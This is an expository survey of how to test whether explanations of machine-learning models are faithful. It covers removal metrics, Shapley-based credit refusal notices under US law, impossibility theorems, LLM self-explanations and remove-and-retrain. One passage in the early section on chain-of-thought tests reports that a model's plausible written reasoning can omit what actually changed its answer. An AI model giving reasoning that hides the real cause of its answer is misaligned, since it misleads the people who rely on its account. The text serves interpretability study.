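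### A test for each kind of explanation

Even attributions can be interpreted in several ways, and other categories of explanation involve claims that can't be tested by deleting words. The table gives one plausible test for each category, using the CV screener as an example.

| Category | Claim | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The "no" depends on the words with high scores | Delete or mask those words and run the screener again | The support for "no" hardly changes |
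| Counterfactual | This changed CV gets a "yes" | Submit the changed CV | The output is still "no" |
| Text written after the answer | These are the reasons for the "no" | Insert words that change the output, then read the new explanation | The explanation leaves out the inserted words |
| Chain of thought | The answer came from the written reasoning | Add something to the input that biases the answer | The answer shifts, and the reasoning never mentions the cause |
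| Internal parts | The network uses the information in this part | Change the part's activity while the network runs | The output stays the same |

The tests for attributions and counterfactuals follow directly from the claims. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies both tests to explanations that language models write about themselves. If the model lists important words, those words should substantially affect its prediction, and if it writes a counterfactual, the researchers feed the new text back to see whether the label changes. Dasgupta and colleagues define a counterfactual more strictly, as the *closest* input with a different output, and running the model once cannot show that no closer input would also change the output.

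The tests for written text are more one-sided. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes the inserted-word test, which comes from Atanasova and colleagues. They train a helper model to find insertions that change the output, and they judge an explanation unfaithful if it doesn't mention the inserted words. This can catch an omission, but an explanation that mentions the words may still be wrong about everything else in the CV, so passing is weak evidence of faithfulness. The same applies to the test for chains of thought. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues used this test to show that plausible reasoning can leave out what changed the answer.

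Explanations of a network's internal parts can confuse information that is present with information that the network uses. A part of the screener might reliably register the applicant's sex without affecting the decision. According to *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, causal mediation analysis, which traces an effect through intermediate steps, separates the two.

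*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. To test this, the observer makes predictions with and without the explanation, and the tester checks whether the explanation improves them. One could try to replace the whole table with this single principle, since it suits any explanation an observer can read and captures much of what people want explanations for. But the tester would still have to choose the related inputs, the observer, and how to average the results.

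### Category or use

Madsen and colleagues demand a measurable definition in each category, which would give the table roughly one row per category. Shanklin and colleagues doubt that the category alone can determine the definition. They rewrote eight published measures, all for attributions or rationales, in their three-part form. Two check whether the scores track changes in the model's output. Three check whether disturbing the highlighted features changes the output. The other three check whether the output stays much the same when only those features remain, or when the others are disturbed. Taking one measure from each group, Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They don't prove this for all eight, but measures that reward such different responses seem unlikely to always agree. Jacovi and Goldberg had already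 noted in 2020 that some researchers erased the most relevant parts of an input and expected the decision to change, while others erased the least relevant parts and expected it to stay the same.

This kind of disagreement could arise because people mean different things by "faithful", or because they mean the same thing but measure it with error. Shanklin and colleagues favour a third explanation, that everyone shares a requirement that leaves the details open. They can rule out measurement error, since the measures disagree even when computed exactly. Their case against a deeper disagreement about meaning is weaker, because they include only measures that judge an explanation by the model's outputs on different inputs. By design, their comparison excludes anyone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the internal computation. They fairly limit their conclusion to measures for attributions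 and rationales, but this leaves out the last row of the table and tests that alter the model itself, such as scrambling its weights.

Shanklin and colleagues say the use of an explanation should settle any details that the general requirement leaves open. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives two cases that support them. In the first, a refused loan applicant receives a list of features to change. If the list includes a feature that doesn't matter to the model, she may spend a year improving it for nothing. In the second, a scientist uses an explanation of a protein model to look for new research leads. She can weed out irrelevant features herself, but she will never learn about the ones that are missing. Both people have the same kind of explanation, a list of important features, but the measure that suits one would mislead the other.

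Madsen and colleagues rightly warn that if every explanation comes with its own definition, nobody can compare methods, and a company can pick the definition under which its favourite explanation does best. Justifying a definition by how the explanation will be used doesn't prevent this, because the company can also choose how to describe the use. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want reasons that an outsider can examine, which may come from the explanation's form, the rules that govern it, or the purposes it serves. Whoever reports a score should publish the definition and its justification.

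The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Madsen and colleagues ask for a definition that works for all methods within a category, which still allows one definition for loan applicants and another for scientists. A fair comparison requires settling the definition before seeing the scores and applying it to every method. The category narrows down the possible claims, and we have to choose among them based on how the explanation will be used. How far the use can guide that choice is clearest when the law states the use.

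### The reasons a US lender must give

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. This duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which implements it. The official interpretation by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must state the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she cannot see what that has to do with her creditworthiness, so the rule puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility.

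The rules are less strict about the rest. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help, or a single method for choosing them. The lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people whose total score was at or slightly above the passing minimum. It may also compare her with the average of all applicants, or use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

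Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes for the duty. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that they could improve or correct a mistake in their records. In 2022 the Bureau issued guidance confirming that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much other guidance, but the statute and the official interpretation remain in effect.

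### Dividing a refusal among its causes

On a traditional scorecard, each factor earns points that add up to the total, so the lender can subtract the applicant's points from the benchmark's, factor by factor. A neural network has no separate points to subtract, because the effect of one factor can depend on another. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed choosing a reference applicant whom the model would approve, taking the difference between the two applicants' log-odds of default, and dividing it among the factors using Shapley values.

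Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Imagine that the players join one at a time and that each receives the amount by which the total rises when they join. This depends on the order, so one averages over all possible orders. In the credit version, the players are factors, and a factor joins by switching from the reference applicant's value to the refused applicant's. If there are *K* factors, the share of factor *k* is

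*φ*ₖ = Σ [|*S*|! (*K* − |*S*| − 1)! / *K*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*k*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over all sets *S* of other factors. For each set, *v*(*S*) is the model's log-odds for a hybrid applicant who has the refused applicant's values for the factors in *S* and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *k*. Shapley proved that only this division satisfies a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole difference and that a factor that never affects the output gets nothing. With ten factors, the lender runs the model on 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hybrids. Some hybrids may be unlike any real applicant, so Nair and colleagues suggest treating closely related factors as one.

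The lender then states the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is the same as choosing the notice with the highest score on a certain faithfulness measure. The measure's comparisons replace random groups of the refused applicant's factors with the reference applicant's values. For each group, the measure records how far the log-odds fall and what fraction of the notice's factors the group contains. Its aggregation rule is the correlation between these two quantities. A lender that scored its notices on this measure would always find them the best possible for their length. The score could never reveal a fault in the procedure, so it is more useful to ask whether the measure suits the notice.

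### Compared with whom?

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference applicant open. They suggest high or middling values of each factor, or the point closest to the refused applicant at which the model would approve her. The closest point shows her the smallest change that would have led to approval. But it differs for each applicant, which could be hard to explain to customers, and the lender knows the approval boundary only approximately.

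In the demonstration on simulated data, the model refuses anyone whose default probability is above 25%. The reference applicant has the 75th-percentile value of every factor and a default probability of 1.6%. One refused applicant, at 29.4%, has log-odds of −0.88 against the reference's −4.12, a difference of 3.24. After grouping related factors, the procedure attributes 59% of this difference to the age of her credit history and 36% to the number of recent inquiries (lenders' requests to see her file). But the cutoff is at −1.10, so she missed it by about 0.22, or 7% of the difference. The other 93% lies between the cutoff and the reference applicant. Most of the explanation is therefore about why she falls short of an ideal customer, but she wants to know why she was refused.

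Shanklin and colleagues think the reference should be near the line between refusal and approval, because the notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it and should show the applicant where she fell short. They also cite the method in the regulation that uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The regulation supports them less firmly than this suggests, because it equally allows a comparison with all applicants. Their argument from the purpose of the notice seems stronger.

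Even among references near the approval line, the choice of reference can change the main reason given for a denial. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) who was using 53% of her revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her largest disadvantage was the delinquency. Compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, who used 27% of their credit on average, it was her revolving credit use. The broad comparison explains why she failed when most others near the line passed. The narrower one explains why she failed when people with similar histories passed, which may help her more, since she can pay down a balance sooner than a missed payment will stop counting against her. Both answers are accurate, but a notice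 that gives only the leading reason can include only one of them.

### Factors that act together

Deciding how to treat factors that combine is harder. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only if both are present. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Whichever of the first two factors is added second contributes the whole 4, so averaging over the orders in which factors can be added gives them 2 each. A notice with two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the utilisation figure in her file was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

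Shanklin and colleagues point out that the lender also can't reliably rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place. Each factor therefore gets an effect of zero, although together they are responsible for the whole penalty. The table shows both cases, with the either-factor penalty also set at 4.

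| Factor | Shapley share in both cases | Fall if corrected alone, when the penalty needs both factors | Fall if corrected alone, when either factor triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley shares are the same in both cases, but in one the applicant can remove the penalty by fixing either factor, and in the other she has to fix both. The shares are a reasonable way to divide responsibility for the gap without counting the same 4 points twice, but they are a poor basis for deciding what she should change.

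One alternative is to score the reasons as a pair, by how far the log-odds fall when the applicant corrects both. When the penalty needs both factors, the best pair is delinquency with either credit history or utilisation, which lowers the log-odds by 7, compared with 5.5 for the pair that the Shapley procedure selects. When either factor triggers the penalty, the best pair is delinquency and inquiries. This gives sensible advice in both cases, but in the first it leaves out one of two equally responsible factors, and the regulation forbids leaving out a principal reason. The lender could avoid the problem here by listing all four factors, but would still have to choose if the model had thirty.

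Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who ranks reasons by Shapley share must justify using a division of joint effects to decide what applicants learn. They leave the assessment and aggregation rules for future work. So even where the law states the purposes of an explanation, the intended use determines only part of the definition. The purposes may also require different information. An applicant who wants to improve needs the few factors whose correction would help most, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs to know whether a forbidden factor had any effect. If that factor's share is small, it might never appear on the lender's notices.

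## Scoring feature attributions by removing features

Most methods for producing feature attributions either take derivatives of the output or alter the input and record what happens. The gradient method uses the derivatives at the input itself, while integrated gradients adds them up along a straight line from a baseline input *b*, such as a blank image, to the real input *x*. With *f* for the model's output, feature *j* gets the score

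(*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼ*f*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)) d*t*.

As Dasgupta and colleagues describe it, the simple model that LIME fits is usually linear and takes the presence or absence of each word as input. Its coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses Shapley values, which the Wells Fargo credit procedure also uses to divide up the refusal.

### The removal test

Suppose the CV screener gives "no" a probability of 0.95. The tester ranks the words by their scores, deletes the top few, runs the screener again and records how far the probability of "no" has fallen. Deleting almost any words may change the output a little, if only because the remaining text is unlike the model's training data, so she also measures the fall after deleting the same number of words at random. If deleting the top-ranked words lowers the probability no more than deleting random ones, the ranking is useless for explaining what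 the output depends on.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets for testing explanations, turned this procedure into two scores. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its original output, *r* the rationale, and *x*∖*r* the text without the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*∖*r*),

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*).

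Comprehensiveness measures how much deleting the rationale lowers the model's output, so a high value is good. Sufficiency measures how much deleting everything else lowers it, so a low value is good, despite the name. A negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with only the rationale than with the full input.

An attribution has no natural cut-off between the words that count as the rationale and the rest. DeYoung and colleagues first took as many words as people had marked on average in the same dataset. They also averaged the scores over several cut-offs, at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. It comes from research on images by Samek and colleagues, who replaced square regions of a picture with random pixels, starting with the region that the heat map ranked highest. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues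 (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use a version with a cut-off after every feature. If the input has *N* features and *x*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the input without the top *i* of them, then

AOPC = (1/*N*) Σ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁽ⁱ⁾)], summed over *i* = 1, …, *N*.

The table gives some of DeYoung and colleagues' results. The first three columns are for film reviews, and the last two are for pairs of sentences where the model predicts whether the second follows from the first. "Match with people" measures how highly each method ranked the words that human annotators marked.

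| Source of the scores | Match with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness (pairs) | Sufficiency (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the film reviews, attention agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three attribution methods, while LIME agreed least with people and did best on both faithfulness scores. Choosing a method by its overlap with human marks would therefore have led to the wrong choice. The sufficiency scores also need a random baseline to be interpretable. On the sentence pairs, attention scored 0.583 and random words scored 0.487, which means that the words attention ranked highest supported the answer less well than random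 words did.

LIME's lead calls for some caution because LIME computes its scores by deleting words and measuring how the output changes, which is nearly what the test does. Edin and colleagues mention critics who regard removal measures as attribution methods themselves, in which case a good score may show only that two methods are similar. Still, a method that deletes words ought to have an advantage when the claim is about what happens when words are deleted.

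DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these tests to models in which one part selects a snippet and a second part decides from that snippet alone. They consider such models faithful by construction. This is true of the second part, which cannot use words it never receives, but the first part receives the whole CV. It could select "two years' experience" from CVs that contain "women's" and a more flattering line from all others. The snippet would then be a poor explanation of why the applicant was rejected, even though it is all the second part received.

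### When a word has a substitute

The two scores can rank the same rationales in opposite orders. For example, suppose a very small model's probability of "no" is 0.10, plus 0.60 if word *a* or word *b* (or both) is present, plus 0.25 if word *c* is present. In the CV, *a* could be "women's" in "women's chess club", *b* could be "women's" in the name of a college, and *c* could be "two years' experience", treated as one word. All three are present, so the output is 0.95.

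| Rationale | Output without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Output with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | 0.95 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| {*c*} | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| {*a*, *b*} | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| {*a*, *c*} | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0 |

{*c*} is the better one-word rationale by comprehensiveness, but {*a*} is better by sufficiency. The measures disagree because *a* and *b* are redundant. Deleting *a* changes nothing because *b* still triggers the same 0.60, so *a* looks irrelevant. When *a* is the only word left, it triggers the 0.60 by itself and looks more important than *c*. Both measurements are correct. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output drops when only that word is removed, and sufficiency measures how much of the output the word can support on its own.

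The two mentions of "women's" together account for more than twice as much of the output as experience does, but an auditor who deleted one word at a time and looked only at comprehensiveness would conclude that the screener relies on experience and not on "women's". The word *a* would even score worse on comprehensiveness than a random choice, since deleting one of the three words at random lowers the output by 0.08 on average.

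The problem also occurs with longer rationales. Of the two-word rationales in the table, {*a*, *b*} has the better comprehensiveness and {*a*, *c*} has the better sufficiency. A rationale with all three words does best on both, but only because it includes everything, so a fair comparison has to use rationales of the same length.

Averaging over cut-offs doesn't help either. Edin and colleagues compute the averaged version of sufficiency by deleting the lowest-ranked words first, so a smaller fall is better. Consider the ranking *a*, *c*, *b*, which is sensible if each further word should add something new. Deleting from the top gives falls of 0, 0.25 and 0.85. Their average, 0.37, is the lowest possible for any order, so this ranking has the worst possible comprehensiveness. Deleting from the bottom gives the same falls, so the ranking also has the best possible sufficiency.

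### Checking the sizes of the scores

Removal tests of this kind use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also tests their sizes. Shanklin and colleagues write it as

INFD(*φ*) = E[(*φ*·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²],

where *φ* is the list of scores, *s* is the model's support for the original output, and *I* is a random change to the input. When the changes are deletions, *I* has a 1 for every deleted word and a 0 for the rest, so *φ*·*I* is the sum of the deleted words' scores. The attribution thus serves as a forecast of how far the output will fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast, and lower is better.

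An attribution's infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes. For example, one attribution for the three-word screener gives each word the fall in output from deleting that word alone, which is (0, 0, 0.25) for *a*, *b* and *c*. A second gives the Shapley values relative to an empty CV, which are (0.30, 0.30, 0.25). If the tester deletes one word at a time, the first attribution has an infidelity of 0 and the second has 0.06. If she deletes two at a time, the first rises to 0.12 because it predicts no fall when both *a* and *b* are deleted, while the second stays at 0.06.

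No list of scores can match both kinds of deletion, because the single deletions require *a* and *b* to have scores of 0, while deleting both requires the scores to add up to 0.60. Edin and colleagues point out the same contradiction in sensitivity-*n*, a related measure that requires scores to sum to the change in output. When features interact, a poor infidelity score can mean either that the attribution method failed or that one number per word is not enough to describe the model.

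Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four features and three candidate attributions, in which a different candidate scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model's full score is 20, and deleting each feature alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution with exactly these values has an infidelity of zero but ranks last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

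### Methods that disagree

The three-word screener also shows that attribution methods can disagree even when none of them is wrong. Single deletions rank *c* first, and Shapley values rank it last. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem, and in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) they report that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed ran into it in their daily work. They want better evaluation measures to help people choose the reliable explanation when two conflict. Such measures would help when one method is bad, but for the three-word screener, the choice of measure determines which method is rated better, so someone has to decide first what the scores should mean.

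Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) observes that practitioners have little evidence about which of two conflicting explanations to trust, if either, and proposes training networks so that the explanation methods agree. The developer can then set the degree of disagreement. The idea is attractive because methods tend to agree on simple models, and a network trained this way may be easier to describe. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so the developer would still have to run a removal test afterwards. Disagreement can also alert people to interactions like the one between *a* and *b*, and training for agreement could remove that warning.

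### Comparing scores across models

A company choosing between two screeners might compare their comprehensiveness scores to see which has the more faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues show that this comparison can mislead even when the explanations are perfect. They take two linear models with four features, each equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. For a linear model the correct attribution is the list of weights, but this attribution scores 0.75 on comprehensiveness for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model scores higher because it relies mostly on one feature, so its output falls sooner as features are removed.

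The score also depends on how the model combines features. If a model needs only one feature of each pair, as with *a* or *b*, deletions have little effect until both are gone. For one such model, the highest score any ranking could reach was 0.60. For a model with the same weights that needed both features of each pair, the lowest possible score was 0.65, so its worst explanation would score higher than the best explanation of the first model.

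Real networks differ in the same way. On short customer reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and mediocre for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw scores across models, and think those studies' conclusions may need to be re-examined.

Their remedy is to rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve for that model and input:

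NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

For the three-word screener, the limits are 0.37 and 0.48. The ranking *c*, *a*, *b* has a raw score of 0.45, which rescales to 0.71. Finding the exact limits requires trying all *N*! orders, which is infeasible beyond about a dozen words, so Edin and colleagues search by keeping only the *B* most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about *B* × *N*² runs of the model. They needed only five partial orders on most of their datasets, but a thousand on news articles.

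Rescaling often changed which model looked most faithful. On the news articles, the rank correlation between the models' raw and rescaled comprehensiveness was 0.25 (1 would mean the same order). The order of the attribution methods changed much less, with a correlation of 0.90. Edin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across datasets, but in their own figures for sufficiency on sentence pairs, the models kept their order exactly and the methods did not. For a single input and a single model, rescaling cannot reorder the methods, because it changes every method's score in the same way. Rescaling also cannot make comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree, because the ranking *a*, *c*, *b* still gets the worst possible value of one and the best possible value of the other.

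### What attributions cannot tell anyone

People often use attributions to answer practical questions. An applicant may want to know whether another year of experience would help, and an auditor whether the model responds to a feature at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods can be no better than guessing at such questions.

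The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the output for *x* minus the average output over the baseline inputs. With a linear method, if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and people often consider this a strength.

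Suppose two screeners each add up a separate contribution from each feature, and we compare an applicant who has six years' experience with a baseline applicant who has none. In the first screener, the contribution of experience to "yes" rises steadily, reaching 0.4 at six years and still rising. In the second, it peaks at 0.6 at four years, then falls to 0.4 at six and keeps falling, perhaps because the screener penalizes overqualified applicants. Any complete and linear method must give experience a score of 0.4 in both cases, because that is the difference from the baseline. Another year of experience would help the applicant with the first screener and hurt with the second, but the scores don't show this difference.

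The theorem generalises this example and has two assumptions. The first is that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, as it does when the baseline is a blank image or a typical training set. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a simple piecewise linear continuation outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this. Now suppose that someone uses the score to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the output rises with experience" and "it falls". Let *p* be the chance of a correct verdict that she can guarantee whenever the first hypothesis holds, and *q* the same for the second. The theorem states that

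*p* + *q* ≤ 1,

which she could match by tossing a coin and ignoring the score.

This guarantee concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range, measured how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

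The theorem does not cover some cases. All the usual methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the plain gradient is enough to show how a model responds to an extremely small change. Anyone who can run the model can also vary the feature and observe the result, without an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would show, with over 90% reliability, whether a model that changes gradually responds to a set of ten pixels, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The theorem also assumes features with a continuous range. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem does not directly cover word deletion.

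The result is easy to overstate, because a score of 0.4 for experience accurately measures the difference from the baseline in both screeners. It is a mistake to use that score to predict the effect of another year of experience. A Shapley share in a credit notice can similarly mislead an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

A more general limit applies to any simple model that stands in for a complicated one near a single input, as LIME's linear model does. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju prove a "no free lunch" theorem in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). Let *G* be the class of simple models, and let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any member of *G* has over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood of the input, there is another neighbourhood where its error reaches at least *d*. The proof constructs this second neighbourhood along the line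 towards the input where the explanation is most wrong. For example, if *G* is the class of straight lines and the complicated model is *x*² between −1 and 1, then *d* is 0.5. The flat line at zero is very accurate near *x* = 0, but it is off by 1 at the ends.

This theorem assumes nothing about the form of the model. It is trivial when *d* is zero, which happens when the model belongs to the simple class. It also matters little if the second neighbourhood is one the user will never encounter. In practice, a good score holds only for the kind of change the tester tried.

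*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that how much an explanation tells us about a model depends on what else we know about the model. Suppose we know the model's output and gradient at one input, and otherwise only that the model is a polynomial. For any other inputs and any labels for them, some polynomial fits those labels and still has the right output and gradient at the first input. The explanation therefore rules out nothing about the model's other decisions. If we also know a limit *β* on how quickly the gradient can change, then a step of length *λ* in a direction with positive slope *k* raises the output by at least *λk* − *βλ*²/2. This bound is positive for every step shorter than 2*k*/*β*, so we can predict that any such step will raise the output.

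Retraining a model creates a further difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, and doesn't refer to sums.) The core of the proof assumes only that there are equally good models that use the features differently. Suppose one version of the screener relies on the club and an equally accurate version relies on the college. A faithful ranking would have to change between versions, so it could be stable only by leaving the two features tied, which would make it incomplete. The result doesn't rule out a faithful explanation of one fixed model, but it does mean that a company cannot promise applicants that their ranked reasons will stay the same after every retraining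 and also be true.

### Large language models

The amount of computation is a serious obstacle for large language models, because every deletion requires another run of the model. For a 100-word CV, a full removal curve takes 100 runs, and finding the limits for rescaling with five partial orders takes about 50,000. Edin and colleagues needed roughly a minute for this on one graphics processor, with a model of 110 million parameters. Large language models are far bigger, and a company that rents one pays for every run.

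Prompting the model for the scores would take much less computation than removing features and rerunning it. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested this with three language models on ten datasets. The models had to decide whether two records, such as two listings for a camera, describe the same thing, and give an importance score for each field or word. The researchers used some prompts that requested only the answer and scores, some that requested step-by-step reasoning first, and some that included ten worked examples. The scores were often unstable and only weakly faithful in removal tests. When prompted to explain how they had arrived at the scores, different models gave largely inconsistent accounts. Methods that altered the records and reran the model did significantly better.

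Teofili and colleagues count a ranking as faithful if masking its top features reduces the model's performance the most. This works when the model's answer is correct, but masking the features that caused a wrong answer could improve performance, so a faithful explanation of a mistake might score poorly. Comprehensiveness avoids this problem by measuring how much support for the model's own answer falls.

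Teofili and colleagues also propose a compromise called ELLMER. It uses the features that the language model ranks highest under the three kinds of prompt only to decide which alterations to try first, then reruns the model to determine which features go in the explanation. The explanations were about as good as those from the more computationally intensive methods, with as little as a tenth of the computation.

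## Making the removal test fair

A removal test gives a network incomplete inputs, although the network was trained on complete ones. The CV screener may have trained on thousands of CVs, none of which had every fifth word missing. Such an input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the network's behaviour on it may be arbitrary. If the probability of "no" falls when the tester deletes "women's", the network may have depended on the word, or the gap itself may have changed the output.

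*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how serious this is for photographs. A network classified 76.68% of complete images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. New networks trained on images with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed to classify the images, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

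Comparing the result with random deletions helps only if random gaps make the input as unusual for the network as the chosen gaps do. This is doubtful when the test removes one solid patch highlighted by a heat map and the random control removes scattered dots. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase et al., 2021) studies explanations scored by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which both depend on the model's output for altered inputs. Sufficiency seems more vulnerable to this problem, because scoring a three-word rationale in a 300-word CV means removing the other 297 words, whereas comprehensiveness removes only the three.

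### Retraining on what is left

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester computes a heat map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. She trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. She repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. If the heat maps rank the important pixels highest, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removal.

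They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. Without retraining, removing features in this order quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy, so the wrong ranking looked informative. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until the 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

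On three collections of photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation seemed to work when the network wasn't retrained. After retraining, they did no better than random rankings, and often worse. They also didn't beat an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. But two variants, one that squares the scores before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

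These two variants may have won for reasons other than faithfulness. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both removed whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a retrained network can probably compensate for scattered gaps more easily than for a missing object. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores, consistent with this explanation. A method might therefore score well partly because of the shape of its maps.

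A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the heat maps explain. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That is plausible on average, but the test can still mislead for a particular model. Suppose past hiring decisions can be predicted equally well from experience or from the names of clubs, and the deployed screener uses only experience, so an explanation that names experience is correct. If the tester masks experience in all the CVs and retrains, the new screener can learn to use the clubs instead. Its accuracy then doesn't drop, so the correct explanation gets a poor score.

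### Removing the substitutes as well

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) proposes Recursive ROAR to deal with such substitutes. The tester masks the top 10% of words in each text and retrains the model, as before. She then computes new explanations from the retrained model, uses them to choose another 10% of the words to mask, and retrains again, repeating this until every word is masked. If the screener now relies on clubs instead of experience, a faithful method should mark the clubs, and the next round removes them. On the artificial data with 16 features, Recursive ROAR matched the correct removal order, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

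The result is a curve of performance against the share of words masked, which Madsen and colleagues reduce to one number. Let *r*ᵢ be the share masked at step *i*, *p*ᵢ the performance when the explanation chooses the words, *b*ᵢ the performance when chance chooses them, and *b*_I the performance with everything masked. The relative area between the curves, or RACU, is

RACU = Σ (*r*ᵢ₊₁ − *r*ᵢ)[(*b*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) + (*b*ᵢ₊₁ − *p*ᵢ₊₁)] / Σ (*r*ᵢ₊₁ − *r*ᵢ)[(*b*ᵢ − *b*_I) + (*b*ᵢ₊₁ − *b*_I)].

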